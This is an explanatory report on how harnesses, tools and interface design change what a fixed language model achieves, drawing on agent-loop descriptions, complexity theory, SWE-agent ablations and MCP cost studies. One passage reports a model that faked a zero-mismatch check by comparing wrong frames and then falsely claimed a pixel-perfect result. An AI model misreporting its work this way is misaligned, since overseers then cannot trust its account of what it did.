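# Interface leverage in AI systems: how tools, interfaces and harnesses extend what a fixed model can do

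## What are a model, a harness and interface leverage?

Interface leverage is the change in an AI system's performance when developers alter the software around a trained model without changing the model. Most of the systems discussed here run on large language models, which take in text and produce text. Such a model cannot open a file, search the web or run the code it writes on its own, so engineers surround it with software called a harness. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, keeps records and determines when the work is over. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses for programming. The same model can score differently on the same test under two harnesses, so a test score alone does not measure how good the model is.

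The phrase "interface leverage" has no settled technical use. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of AI systems under banking rules, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a paper on testing infrastructure, both use "harness effect". Many papers write "scaffold" or "scaffolding", which Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) treat as a synonym for "harness" in *MedicalHarness*. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use "post-training enhancements", a wider category that includes some further training of the model. The closest term is "performance lever", which Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) apply to harness design in their survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*.

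### Weights, and what one call does

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that determine what the function computes. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit until the model's outputs fit the training data. California's law on frontier AI, as reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts. The five models that Wang and colleagues tested have between 26 billion and 120 billion parameters. After training, the weights don't change unless someone trains the model further, which practitioners call fine-tuning.

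Using the model means calling it. A call starts with a piece of text, the prompt, which software cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary). The model computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in a survey of language models that work inside larger programs, write the result as a product of probabilities:

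$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output of $N$ tokens, and $\theta$ are the weights. The right-hand side contains only the weights and the text so far, with no term for earlier calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the bare model a "stateless text-completion engine".

A chat program seems to remember the conversation because it sends the whole conversation again with every new message. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes this as the default. A developer can even write the earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them. Anthropic also has a trial feature that stores the conversation on its own servers, so the developer sends only what is new. In both cases, the conversation is stored outside the model's weights.

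A call can include only a limited amount of history. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output combined.

### One run of an agent

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an unusually concrete account of a harness at work. It follows a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project.

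Codex first builds the prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the system may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's sentence. A tool is a program that the model can call through the harness. The tools in Bolin's example include a shell for running commands, a web search and a tool for keeping a plan.

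The harness then calls the model. In the example, the model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to run the command that prints the README. The model can't run the command itself, so the harness runs it and adds the request and the printed text to the end of the prompt. The harness then calls the model again with the longer prompt. The model might next request an edit, and the harness would make the edit and append the result. The cycle repeats until the model outputs only a message for the user, here that the diagram is in place, and no tool request. The harness can also end a run earlier, for instance after a maximum number of steps.

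Every call resends everything, so the total amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, as Bolin concedes. But each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse the computation it has already done on that part. The context window is the harder limit, because a single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. Once the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after each tool result whether the accumulated text has passed the threshold for compaction.

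A model and a harness that act in repeated steps towards a goal make up an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as the degenerate case, an agent that gets one call and takes no outside action. Wang and colleagues give the general case a compact form. For them a harness $h$ consists of three procedures, and on a given task it repeats the following steps, here in simplified notation, until the third procedure, $T_h$, ends the run:

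$$s \;\xrightarrow{\;C_h\;}\; c \;\xrightarrow{\;m\;}\; a \;\xrightarrow{\;U_h\;}\; (o, s')$$

$C_h$ builds the context $c$ from the current state $s$, which consists of the history, the files, the plan and the remaining budget. The model $m$ then produces an output $a$. $U_h$ carries out that output, collects the observation $o$ and updates the state to $s'$, which starts the next round. The model performs only the middle step, and everything it receives about the task comes through $C_h$.

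The interface is the part of the harness that determines how the model receives information about its surroundings and how it can act on them. Guo and colleagues divide a harness into six parts, two of which belong to the interface. One turns raw signals, such as terminal output or screenshots, into something the model can use, and the other turns the model's output into operations. The remaining four manage the context, the loop, the stored records and the checks.

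People disagree about what counts as a harness. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) notes that the word already referred to software that runs tests on a program and to software that grades a model. He reserves "agent harness" for a system that has a loop, tools, active management of the context and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A script that sends one question and prints the reply would not qualify. His definition is too narrow for measuring leverage, because rewording the prompt in that script can also change the score, and the measurement has to include that change. This report therefore uses "harness" to mean all the software around the model.

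*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) errs in the other direction. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, but includes the choice of model in the harness. Under that definition, a team could switch to a stronger model and attribute the improvement to better harness design.

### Leverage as a difference between two scores

Write $B(M,H)$ for the score that model $M$ gets on some benchmark under harness $H$. The leverage of $H$ is then

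$$L = B(M,H) - B(M,H_0)$$

where $H_0$ is a baseline harness that whoever reports the number has to state. An invented example shows why. Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks. A script pastes each task into a prompt and takes the first reply as final, and the model solves 20. Under a simple loop with a shell it solves 50. Under a more elaborate harness, which also runs the project's tests and sends failures back, it solves 60. The leverage of the elaborate harness is 40 points against the script and 10 points against the simple loop. Both figures are correct. The seller of the elaborate harness will probably quote the first, and an engineer who already has the simple loop needs the second. Against a rival harness under which the model solves 65, the leverage is minus 5.

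The difference in leverage between two harnesses does not depend on the baseline, because $B(M,H_0)$ cancels when one leverage is subtracted from the other. For example, the statistical analysis in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* uses the alphabetically first harness as its reference and sets that harness's effect to zero. The estimated harness effects then range from −0.042 to 0.045 in raw score units. Choosing a different reference could change whether a given harness shows a gain or a loss, but the gap between the best and the worst would still be 0.087.

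The formula also includes the model, $M$, so a leverage figure for one model may not hold for another. *The Harness Is the Model* compared four models under five harnesses, with 156 cases for each pairing, and measured how often the system handled a case correctly. Averaged over the models, a harness with a reviewer beat one in which the bank's policy was reachable only through search by 4.8 percentage points (92.1% against 87.3%). The gain was 11.5 points for qwen3.8-flash-next, but the choice of harness made no detectable difference for deepseek-v4.1-flash. These results strongly suggest, but do not establish, that the effect varies by model, because the formal test fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

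A clean comparison also requires keeping everything else the same. When Wang and colleagues swapped harnesses, they kept the same tasks, weights, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds. They counted prompts, tool formats, retry rules, stopping rules and sampling settings as part of the harness.

### Why "no harness" is rarely an option

Even a multiple-choice question needs some software around it, so $H_0$ has to include some harness, and a model's score under $H_0$ cannot be credited to the model alone. Anthropic's guide gives an example question about the Latin for "ant", with three options. For an older Claude model, the example code starts the reply with "The answer is (" and allows one token of output, so that the model can only supply the letter. Newer models don't accept a reply that has already been started, so the code instructs them to give only the letter,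 then extracts the text from the response, trims the spaces and checks that the result is A, B or C.

The newer model in the example also reasons before it answers, and the reasoning counts towards the output limit, so the code allows 1,024 tokens. A grader that kept the old limit of one would probably get no letter back and mark the question wrong, even if the model could have answered it correctly. Someone also has to decide whether to retry after a malformed reply. More software runs below the developer's own code. Bolin explains that, with OpenAI's service, the server arranges the instructions, tools and messages into the prompt that the model receives.

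For some tasks, a minimal baseline exists but is useless. Davidson and colleagues give the examples of playing Minecraft and synthesising chemicals, which a bare language model cannot attempt. Its score on these tasks is zero or undefined, so the first harness that works gets credit for the entire result.

### Which improvements leave the weights alone

Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a model after its initial training, mainly to estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. They sorted these methods into five types, and their cost estimates show which examples involved fine-tuning.

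| Type | What it does | Example, with one-time training cost as a share of the original training compute | Weights of the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Gives the model programs to call | Toolformer, with a calculator and a search engine among others: about 0.1% | Changed in this example |
| Prompting | Changes the input text | Solved examples, or a cue to reason step by step: none | Untouched |
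| Scaffolding | Structures the reasoning and links several calls | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions: none | Untouched |
| Solution choice | Produces many answers and selects one | A trained verifier that rates 100 solutions to a maths problem: about 0.05% | Untouched in this example |
| Data | Produces better material for fine-tuning | Minerva, trained on cleaned scientific text: about 10% | Changed |

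Prompting and scaffolding count as interface leverage, but data does not. In 2023, Toolformer needed fine-tuning to use its calculator. Current models learn a general format for tool calls during their ordinary training, as Lin and colleagues describe. A developer can then add a tool by describing it in the prompt, so adding a tool is now usually a change to the harness. Choosing among solutions is a mixed case. Taking the most common of fifty answers requires no training. A verifier does need training, but it is a second model in the harness, and the first model still writes the solutions.

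Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap, and other authors classify methods differently. Davidson and colleagues classify "tree of thoughts", a method in which a model proposes and rates many partial solutions, as scaffolding. Lin and colleagues do not, because no tool responds between the calls to the model.

Some harness changes only bring out an ability that the model's weights already hold. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and Guo and colleagues describe prompting in these terms. They say a better prompt improves how the task is stated but cannot supply missing knowledge or keep track of a changing situation. Other changes, such as adding a search engine, can supply the missing knowledge. The leverage formula does not separate these two effects, so a ten-point gain may mean that the old instructions were badly worded or that the new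 harness provided a database the task required. Finding out which requires changing one part at a time. Wang and colleagues built a small harness for this purpose, in which they could switch off the summarising of old history, the running plan or the direct listing of tools without changing the rest of the loop.

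## Why can simple software around a model compute what the model alone cannot?

A harness can raise a model's score in three ways, even when the model's instructions were already clear. It can call the model many times and store intermediate results between calls, which allows a longer computation than a single call. It can supply information and actions that the weights do not contain, such as today's exchange rate or the ability to save a file. It can also return evidence of mistakes that does not come from the model's own judgement, such as a failed test. An agent fixing a bug usually benefits from all three, but they have different limits. For example, longer reasoning by the model can replace some of the stored computation but cannot supply an exchange rate from after training ended.

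### Repeated calls with stored state

A model keeps nothing between calls and can read only a limited amount of text in each. A deterministic model that reads text of bounded length is therefore equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, as Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Schuurmans combined an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with an external read-write memory. Without any change to the model's weights, the combination can exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any algorithm.

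That result depends on unlimited memory, which no real system has. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) studied a much more ordinary harness, partly to explain why models they had trained to imitate a harness performed worse than the harness itself. Their harness searches a graph, a set of points with arrows between some of them, to decide whether a route along the arrows leads from a start point to a target. The points stand for states of a piece of reasoning and the arrows for valid steps, so finding a route is a simplified version of finding a proof or a plan.

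In this construction, the model only answers whether an arrow leads directly from one given point to another. The harness keeps a list of visited points and a frontier of the points reached in the latest round. In each round, it queries the model about every pair of a frontier point and an unvisited point. Any unvisited point that an arrow leads to from the frontier joins the visited list and the next frontier. The search stops when the frontier is empty, and the answer is yes if the target is on the visited list.

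Take six points with the arrows 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 4→1, 4→6 and 5→6. Does a route lead from 1 to 6?

| Round | Frontier | Queries to the model | Arrows found | Visited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 (from 1 to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6) | 1→2, 1→3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 6 (from 2 and from 3 to 4, 5 and 6) | 2→4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 (from 4 to 5 and 6) | 4→6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 (from 6 to 5) | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |

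After 14 queries the frontier is empty and point 6 is on the visited list, so the answer is yes. The harness never queries the arrow from 4 back to 1, because 1 is already on the list. Without the list, the search could repeat the loop 1, 2, 4 forever. If we delete the arrow 4→6, the search ends after 13 queries and the answer is no, even though the arrow 5→6 still points to the target.

Each point enters the frontier at most once, so searching a graph with $N$ points takes at most $N^2$ calls. The harness stores only three lists of $N$ bits (visited points, current frontier and next frontier) and a few counters. In the example, the lists take 18 bits in total.

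### Why one pass through the model is not enough

Gai and colleagues use circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, to compare the search with the model alone. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Gates on the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another.

The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a fixed depth, however large the input. Each gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The model's query about a single arrow belongs to AC0. For six points, the circuit has one part for each of the 36 ordered pairs. Each part checks that its pair is the one in the query and that the graph has that arrow, and an OR gate combines the 36 results. A larger graph needs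 more gates but no extra depth.

TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so let a circuit count. This class limits what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do in one pass. A transformer sends its input through the same number of layers whether the input is short or long. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 result that a TC0 circuit can compute any single pass of a fixed-depth transformer if the context length is polynomial and the numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

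NL is defined by memory rather than depth. It contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, if the machine is allowed to guess. The answer is yes if at least one series of guesses succeeds. Deciding whether a route exists is in NL because the machine needs to store only its current point and the number of steps so far. At each step it guesses the next point and checks that an arrow leads there, and it gives up after $N$ steps. With a million points, each stored number takes about 20 bits.

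Reachability, the problem of deciding whether a route exists, is also NL-complete, which means that every other problem in NL can be converted into a reachability problem. A machine that solves an NL problem has so little memory that, on a given input, it has only polynomially many configurations, where a configuration is a full snapshot of its memory, internal state and reading position. These configurations form the points of a graph, with an arrow from one to another wherever a single step of the machine leads from the first to the second. The machine can accept the input exactly when a route leads from its starting configuration to an accepting one. Because the machine reads one symbol at a time, each arrow depends on at most one bit of the input, so an AC0 circuit can construct the whole graph.

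Suppose a fixed-depth transformer could correctly decide reachability in any graph in one pass. A TC0 circuit could then do the same. Connecting the AC0 circuit that draws the graph to this TC0 circuit would give a fixed-depth circuit that solves any problem in NL, so all of NL would lie inside TC0. Complexity theorists widely believe that it does not, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer exists, but the harness above solves every case in polynomial time with a model that only looks up arrows.

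The argument also covers a model that writes a short chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model produces before its answer. Each new token goes back into the input, so a chain gives the model extra sequential steps. Gai and colleagues allow a chain of $\lceil c\log_2(n+1)\rceil$ tokens, where $n$ is the input length and $c$ is any fixed whole number. With an alphabet $\Sigma$, the number of possible chains is then at most polynomial:

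$$|\Sigma|^{\lceil c\log_2(n+1)\rceil} \;\le\; |\Sigma|\,(n+1)^{c\log_2|\Sigma|}$$

For example, with an alphabet of two symbols, $c=1$ and an input of a million bits, the chain has 20 symbols, so there are 1,048,576 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, keep the one the model would write, and read off its answer. This adds only two levels of depth, so the model with its short chain is still in TC0.

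Many separate attempts do not make up for the missing state either. *Let Me Think!* (2025) compares one long chain of thought with a majority vote over many short ones on a connectivity problem in undirected graphs. According to Gai and colleagues, a single chain of polynomial length can solve the problem, but polynomially many short chains cannot, again under a standard conjecture.

### How much the theorem proves

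The theorem depends on the unproved claim that NL is not contained in TC0. It is also a worst-case result, which rules out only a model that is right about every graph of every size, so a model that failed on one graph in a billion would be consistent with it.

It does not apply to small inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer of depth $d$ can solve graph connectivity for contexts of length up to $2^{O(d)}$, so each additional layer can multiply the context length it handles. A current model should have no trouble with the six-point example. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reviews experiments consistent with this, in which frontier models were almost perfect on small graphs and the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew.

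A longer chain of thought can remove the gap, since the model can write the visited list into its own text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the known result that transformers allowed a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. P includes all of NL. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers trained with a long enough scratchpad reached perfect accuracy on random graphs of 5 to 35 points. Gai and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic. They trained small transformers on problems with 20 operations and varied how many steps of the worked solution each model learned to write. Models that wrote few steps did much worse alone than inside a harness that checked every step, while models that wrote 19 or 20 steps did as well alone as with the harness.

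The theorem's restriction to chains of logarithmic length limits how far it applies to today's reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer. The restriction concerns how the chain grows, so no particular number of tokens breaks it, but the theorem doesn't cover a model whose chain lengthens freely as problems get harder. It also gives no reason to expect a gap between the model alone and the model with software on problems that already lie inside TC0.

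One objection to the reachability example is that the software may be doing the computation credited to the model. Breadth-first search is a standard program, and a plain table of arrows could replace the model without changing the result. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) raises this objection against Schuurmans's earlier construction, in which outside code for parsing text took over part of the computation. It then shows that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine unaided if its chain of thought has no length limit. The reachability theorem is still correct, but it is less surprising because much of the extra power comes from a search algorithm that computer scientists already understood. Such a harness is most useful when no simple program can answer the individual queries, such as whether a step in a proof is valid.

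The theorem does not give the size of practical gains, which varied in the paper's experiments. Gai and colleagues gave QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model for olympiad mathematics, a harness that merges several attempted proofs. On 300 problems, they could not distinguish the gain from zero with 5 to 7 calls per problem, but the gain was clear with 40.

### Information and actions outside the weights

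*T1* (2025), a paper on small models that check answers, includes a theorem on how a tool can reduce the information that a model's weights must store. The task is to check whether $a+b=c$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers below $M$. With $M=100$, there are 1,990,000 possible combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Without a tool, the amount of information about the training examples that the weights must store grows at least as fast as $M^3$, so doubling $M$ multiplies this bound by eight. With a tool that does the addition, the requirement falls to zero. The setting is artificial, with one small task and a tool that always works, but it shows how a few lines of ordinary code can replace a great deal of memorisation.

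A better model could learn addition, but making a model larger doesn't help when a task requires a database that was never in the training data, or an action such as changing a customer's booking. The design of such tasks largely guarantees a low score without tools, as in Davidson and colleagues' Minecraft example. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) makes this point about two benchmarks, API-Bank and ToolAlpaca, whose examples all use tools that the designers picked in advance.

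### Feedback from outside the model

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that isolate the value of feedback. The model Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image using the editing program GIMP. Under both harnesses, PI and openJiuwen, it wrote a script without the final command to quit, which left GIMP waiting for input. PI's shell has no default time limit, so the call never returned, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file. openJiuwen's shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then identified the missing command, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed. The paper credits the harness with providing the signal and the model with the recovery, but acknowledges that the successful run was partly lucky because the image was already there.

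A check that the model designs for itself is much weaker evidence. In another task, Kimi K3 had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly, but the harness did not give it the reference for the final test. Under the openJiuwen harness, it built its own comparison, made some real repairs, and then got the mismatch to zero by comparing different frames. It reported a pixel-perfect match, but the grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. The harness had prompted it to check its work again before finishing, and it had reused the same faulty comparison. Under DeepSeek Harness, the same model removed the defect and passed.

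### The harness as a controller

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses control theory to describe both stored state and feedback. A heater on a timer is an open-loop system because it runs regardless of the room's temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and adjusting the heater. The paper treats the model alone as open-loop and the harness as the controller that closes the loop.

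The formulas describe the same loop as those of Wang and colleagues. Here $s_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$, $c(s_t)$ is the only part of it that the model sees, $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $a_t$ is its action, and $\mathcal{C}_H$ is the harness's update after the observation $o_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{C}_H(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

In the failed GIMP run, the state included a program that had been hanging for more than half an hour, but $c(s_t)$ never contained any information about it.

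Zhang and colleagues define three quantities that they consider decisive for long tasks:

- **Stability.** Let $V(s_t)$ be the distance between the current state and the states consistent with the goal. A run is stable if $\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] \le V(s_t)$ at every step, so that on average no step takes it further from the goal.
- **Context drift.** This is $\delta_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_0)$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here the distributions describe numerical representations of the context at step $t$ and at the start. A fast rise is meant to show that information relevant to the task is leaving the window.
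- **Control lag.** This is $\tau = t_c - t_d$, the number of steps between the harness's detection of a problem and the arrival of a corrective signal at the model. If the harness detects a failed edit at step 12 and the model receives the error at step 15, the lag is 3, and the model has spent three steps working as though the edit had succeeded.

A weakness of this definition of drift is that the context should change as work progresses, so even a window full of useful test results may have drifted a long way. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more practical substitute, the share of relevant files, tests and constraints still in the context. They have not measured any of the three quantities, even in their experiment with three models and three harnesses, and they have not yet run the stress test they propose for the theory.

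### Is recovery a property of the harness alone?

Zhang and colleagues go too far in claiming that none of the three quantities is a property of the model. They accept that a better model makes fewer errors, but maintain that the response to an error does not improve with a better model. Yet by their own definitions, stability depends on the next state, which depends on the model's action, and drift depends partly on how much text the model adds to the context. Control lag is the closest to a pure harness property, but it is measured only until the signal arrives, before the model has done anything with it. It also misses errors that the harness never detects, such as the hung GIMP command under PI.

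*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) provides the most direct test. It collected real errors from agents' runs, restored the exact state after each error and let 12 models continue from there under the same harness. In 38 of these cases, the agent was serving a simulated telecom or banking customer and had made an error such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. To recover completely, the model had to fix the error, tell the customer and finish the task within the rules. Without help, GPT-6.1-sol did this in 8 of the 38 cases and the other eleven models in none. Those eleven did not correct a single error even when the harness told them exactly where it was.

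The harness mattered too. When it also supplied a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol completed 13 recoveries and the other eleven models completed 4 in total. Each model had only one attempt per case and condition, so small differences mean little, but the gap between GPT-6.1-sol's eight recoveries and the other models' zero is hard to explain by chance.

Zhang and colleagues could reply that their thesis covers only frontier models of comparable strength, whereas *SecondChance* includes some small ones. But *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in a video game, found a sizeable difference even between two OpenAI models, Astra and Sol. Astra was making progress again within ten decisions of its first error in 65.7% of cases, and Sol in 49.3%. The other four models did so in 21.6% to 25.6% of cases. This recovery rate is nearly the same measure that Zhang and colleagues propose for stability. The comparison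 is looser than the one in *SecondChance*, though, because each model had to recover from its own errors.

Training can also improve recovery. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) fine-tunes a Qwen model on 8,577 examples of successful recovery in computer tasks. This raised the model's score from 19.9% to 35.2% on one measure taken from its own failed states. The same amount of training on ordinary successful runs raised the score only to 23.6%, so most of the gain came from learning to recover. *AgentRewind* (2026) instead keeps the model fixed and adds a recovery layer to the harness. Starting from the same 50 failed states, runs with this layer recovered more often than runs that simply continued.

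The harness therefore controls whether and when a signal arrives, but what happens next depends on both the harness and the model. A model can also make up for a control that the harness lacks. In ten pairs of runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, the model initiated 180 of the 192 responses to failures. PI's lack of a time limit left 34 runs blocked in a final command, but GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on 56% to 67% of its shell calls and got its best scores on two of three benchmarks under PI. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports a similar case in Goose, a harness with no dedicated tool for reading text files. A Qwen model tried to call nonexistent tools 69 times, almost always to read a file, while other models read the files through the shell.

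## How do tools and the form of their interface change what a model gets done?

A tool call involves up to four pieces of text: the tool's description in the prompt, the model's request, the result and, if the call fails, an error message. Engineers can change the form of all four without modifying the model.

### What the model reads and writes

Suppose a model has to open a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a project on GitHub. In one common setup, the prompt contains a tool schema that names the operation (`create_pull_request`), describes it and lists its parameters. The model picks the tool and fills in the parameters. In another setup, the prompt describes little more than a shell, and the model writes the command `gh pr create` with a title and some text. To do this, it has to know GitHub's command-line program from its training or look up the help text.

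A missing or vague tool description makes the model guess, as when the Qwen model called nonexistent tools in Goose. A long list of descriptions takes up context in every call. Requests can fail because the harness can't parse them, or because they refer to something that doesn't exist, such as a line of code the model copied with one space wrong. A search may return thousands of lines, while many shell commands print nothing when they succeed, which a model could mistake for a failure.

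A tool fault is easy to miss when no error message reports it. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fault in its own experiment. A configuration file gave a tool server the name of a credential instead of its value, so GitHub refused every call. The agent completed only part of the task, at a cost that looked normal, and mentioned the problem only in its closing message. After the experimenters corrected the file, the same model and harness completed the task in all three attempts.

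### SWE-agent against a plain shell

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "agent-computer interface" in *SWE-agent* for the commands a model can use and the form in which it receives the computer's responses. They argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need software designed for them. A person can skim past irrelevant text, for example, but a model uses computation on every token and may be distracted by it. Guo and colleagues say *SWE-agent* was the first to show experimentally that interface design matters when the model stays fixed.

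The test was SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 reported problems from 12 Python projects, in which an agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Yang and colleagues ran the comparison with a plain shell on 300 of these tasks, using GPT-4 Turbo. In the shell, the model moved between folders with long chains of `cd`, `ls` and `cat`, and its searches sometimes returned many irrelevant lines. To edit a file, it had to rewrite the whole file or use `sed`, a text-replacement program that is awkward for multi-line changes. Neither method showed the model the edited file.

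SWE-agent left the shell available but provided its own commands for these jobs:

- `find_file`, `search_file` and `search_dir` return at most 50 matches. If there are more, the model gets a request to narrow the search.
- `open`, `goto` and two scrolling commands show a window of up to 100 numbered lines.
- `edit` replaces a range of lines and displays the new version. A program that checks syntax rejects edits that introduce serious errors and shows the model what went wrong.

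The harness also reduced all but the last five results to one line each and sent the model a message when a command succeeded without output.

With a worked demonstration in the prompt, the model solved 18.0% of the tasks using SWE-agent (54 of 300) and 11.0% using the shell, a gain of 7 points. Without a demonstration, it solved 16.3% using SWE-agent and 7.3% using the shell, a gain of 9 points. Yang and colleagues also give the gain as 10.7 points, which matches the difference between SWE-agent with a demonstration and the shell without one.

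They then changed one part of the interface at a time.

| Part | Version in SWE-agent (18.0% solved) | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | `edit` with the syntax check | `edit` without the check: 15.0%; no `edit` command: 10.3% |
| Search | A short list of matches | One match at a time: 12.0%; no search commands: 15.7% |
| File viewer | 100 lines | 30 lines: 14.3%; the whole file: 12.7% |
| History | Last five results in full | Everything in full: 15.0% |

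Removing the editor eliminated the interface's entire advantage over the shell. More surprisingly, a search tool that stepped through matches one by one, as a human's text editor does, was worse than no search tool. The model tended to look at every match until it ran out of money or context. Three percentage points are only nine tasks here, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the drops from removing the editor and from step-by-step search.

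Even with the good editor, at least one edit failed the syntax check in 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. About half of the unsolved tasks failed because the model's fix was wrong or too narrow, which a better editor would not correct.

Later harnesses have dropped most of these commands. Two of SWE-agent's developers released mini-SWE-agent, which *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as about 200 lines of code with a shell as its only tool. According to Zhang and colleagues, the research organisation Epoch AI recommends it for comparing models. Two other minimal harnesses, pi and Tau, completed all eight of their runs in Alier Forment and colleagues' main experiment, at lower cost than the five larger harnesses. Current models can evidently do routine programming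 work through a plain shell. But none of these tests repeats the 2024 comparison, so we can't infer from them how much SWE-agent's commands would still help.

### Tool lists against the command line

In August 2026, Alier Forment and colleagues ran the experiment with pi and Tau to measure the overhead of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an outside service publish its tool schemas to any compatible harness. Practitioners had claimed that MCP used between 3 and 35 times as many tokens as ordinary command-line programs. The researchers ran one task with seven harnesses and five models. The agent had to find an issue in a private GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and report how many files a folder contained. They checked the repository and the file count themselves.

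Five harnesses ran the task both with GitHub's official MCP server, which offers 44 tools, and with only a shell and the `gh` program. Two others, pi and Tau, don't support MCP, so they used only the shell. Not every model ran under every harness.

The choice of harness had the clearest effect on token use. The median completed run took 14,660 input tokens under pi and 288,808 under qwen-code, about 20 times as many, while output length varied only by a factor of 1.7. Part of the gap may reflect the different mixes of models, but a similar gap appeared with a single 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. With only the command line, that model completed the task with 17,416 tokens under Tau and 306,490 under qwen-code, almost 18 times as many. Under Codex with MCP, it took 2.4 million tokens and 108 tool calls.

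Repeated tool descriptions probably explain some of this. With MCP on, Claude Code sent 74 tool schemas with every request, 27 of them for its built-in tools. Even without MCP, its prompt started at about 22,000 tokens, more than pi used for the entire task. Hermes sent seven schemas, including one for a tool that looked up other tools on request and one for a tool that called them by name. Its MCP runs used a median of 70,836 tokens, compared with 216,986 for the harnesses that sent the full list. This compares four runs of one harness with twelve runs of four others, so the lookup method may not be the cause of the difference.

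Token counts also exaggerate the difference in cost, because providers charge less for input they have recently processed. Without MCP, the gap between pi and Claude Code was 28-fold in tokens, but a 90% discount on reused input would make the cost gap roughly 16-fold.

Whether MCP itself uses more tokens than the command line remains unclear. In 13 pairs of completed runs with the same model and harness, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Identical runs of the locally hosted models typically differed by a factor of 1.5, and once by 5.4, so most of these ratios could be noise. Alier Forment and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

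Neither MCP nor the command line clearly improved success. In the main experiment, each failed in 3 of 19 runs, and in a later set of repeats, each completed 25 of 29. Excluding the smallest model leaves three failures with MCP and one with the command line in the main experiment, out of 14 runs each, but the experimenters chose this split after seeing the results. With MCP, qwen-code running GLM-5.2 completed none of its four attempts. The task favoured the command line, since GitHub has a mature command-line program that models know from training. A service without one could give a different result.

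Agents don't always use the tools they are given, which can easily spoil such comparisons. In an earlier trial with the MCP server connected, only 6 of 21 runs used MCP tools exclusively, and another 6 did everything through the shell. Telling the agent which interface to use made little difference. Removing the shell's credentials worked better, although a few agents still mixed in other tools. A study that doesn't check which tools the agents called may report the shell's cost as MCP's.

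### Changing one tool

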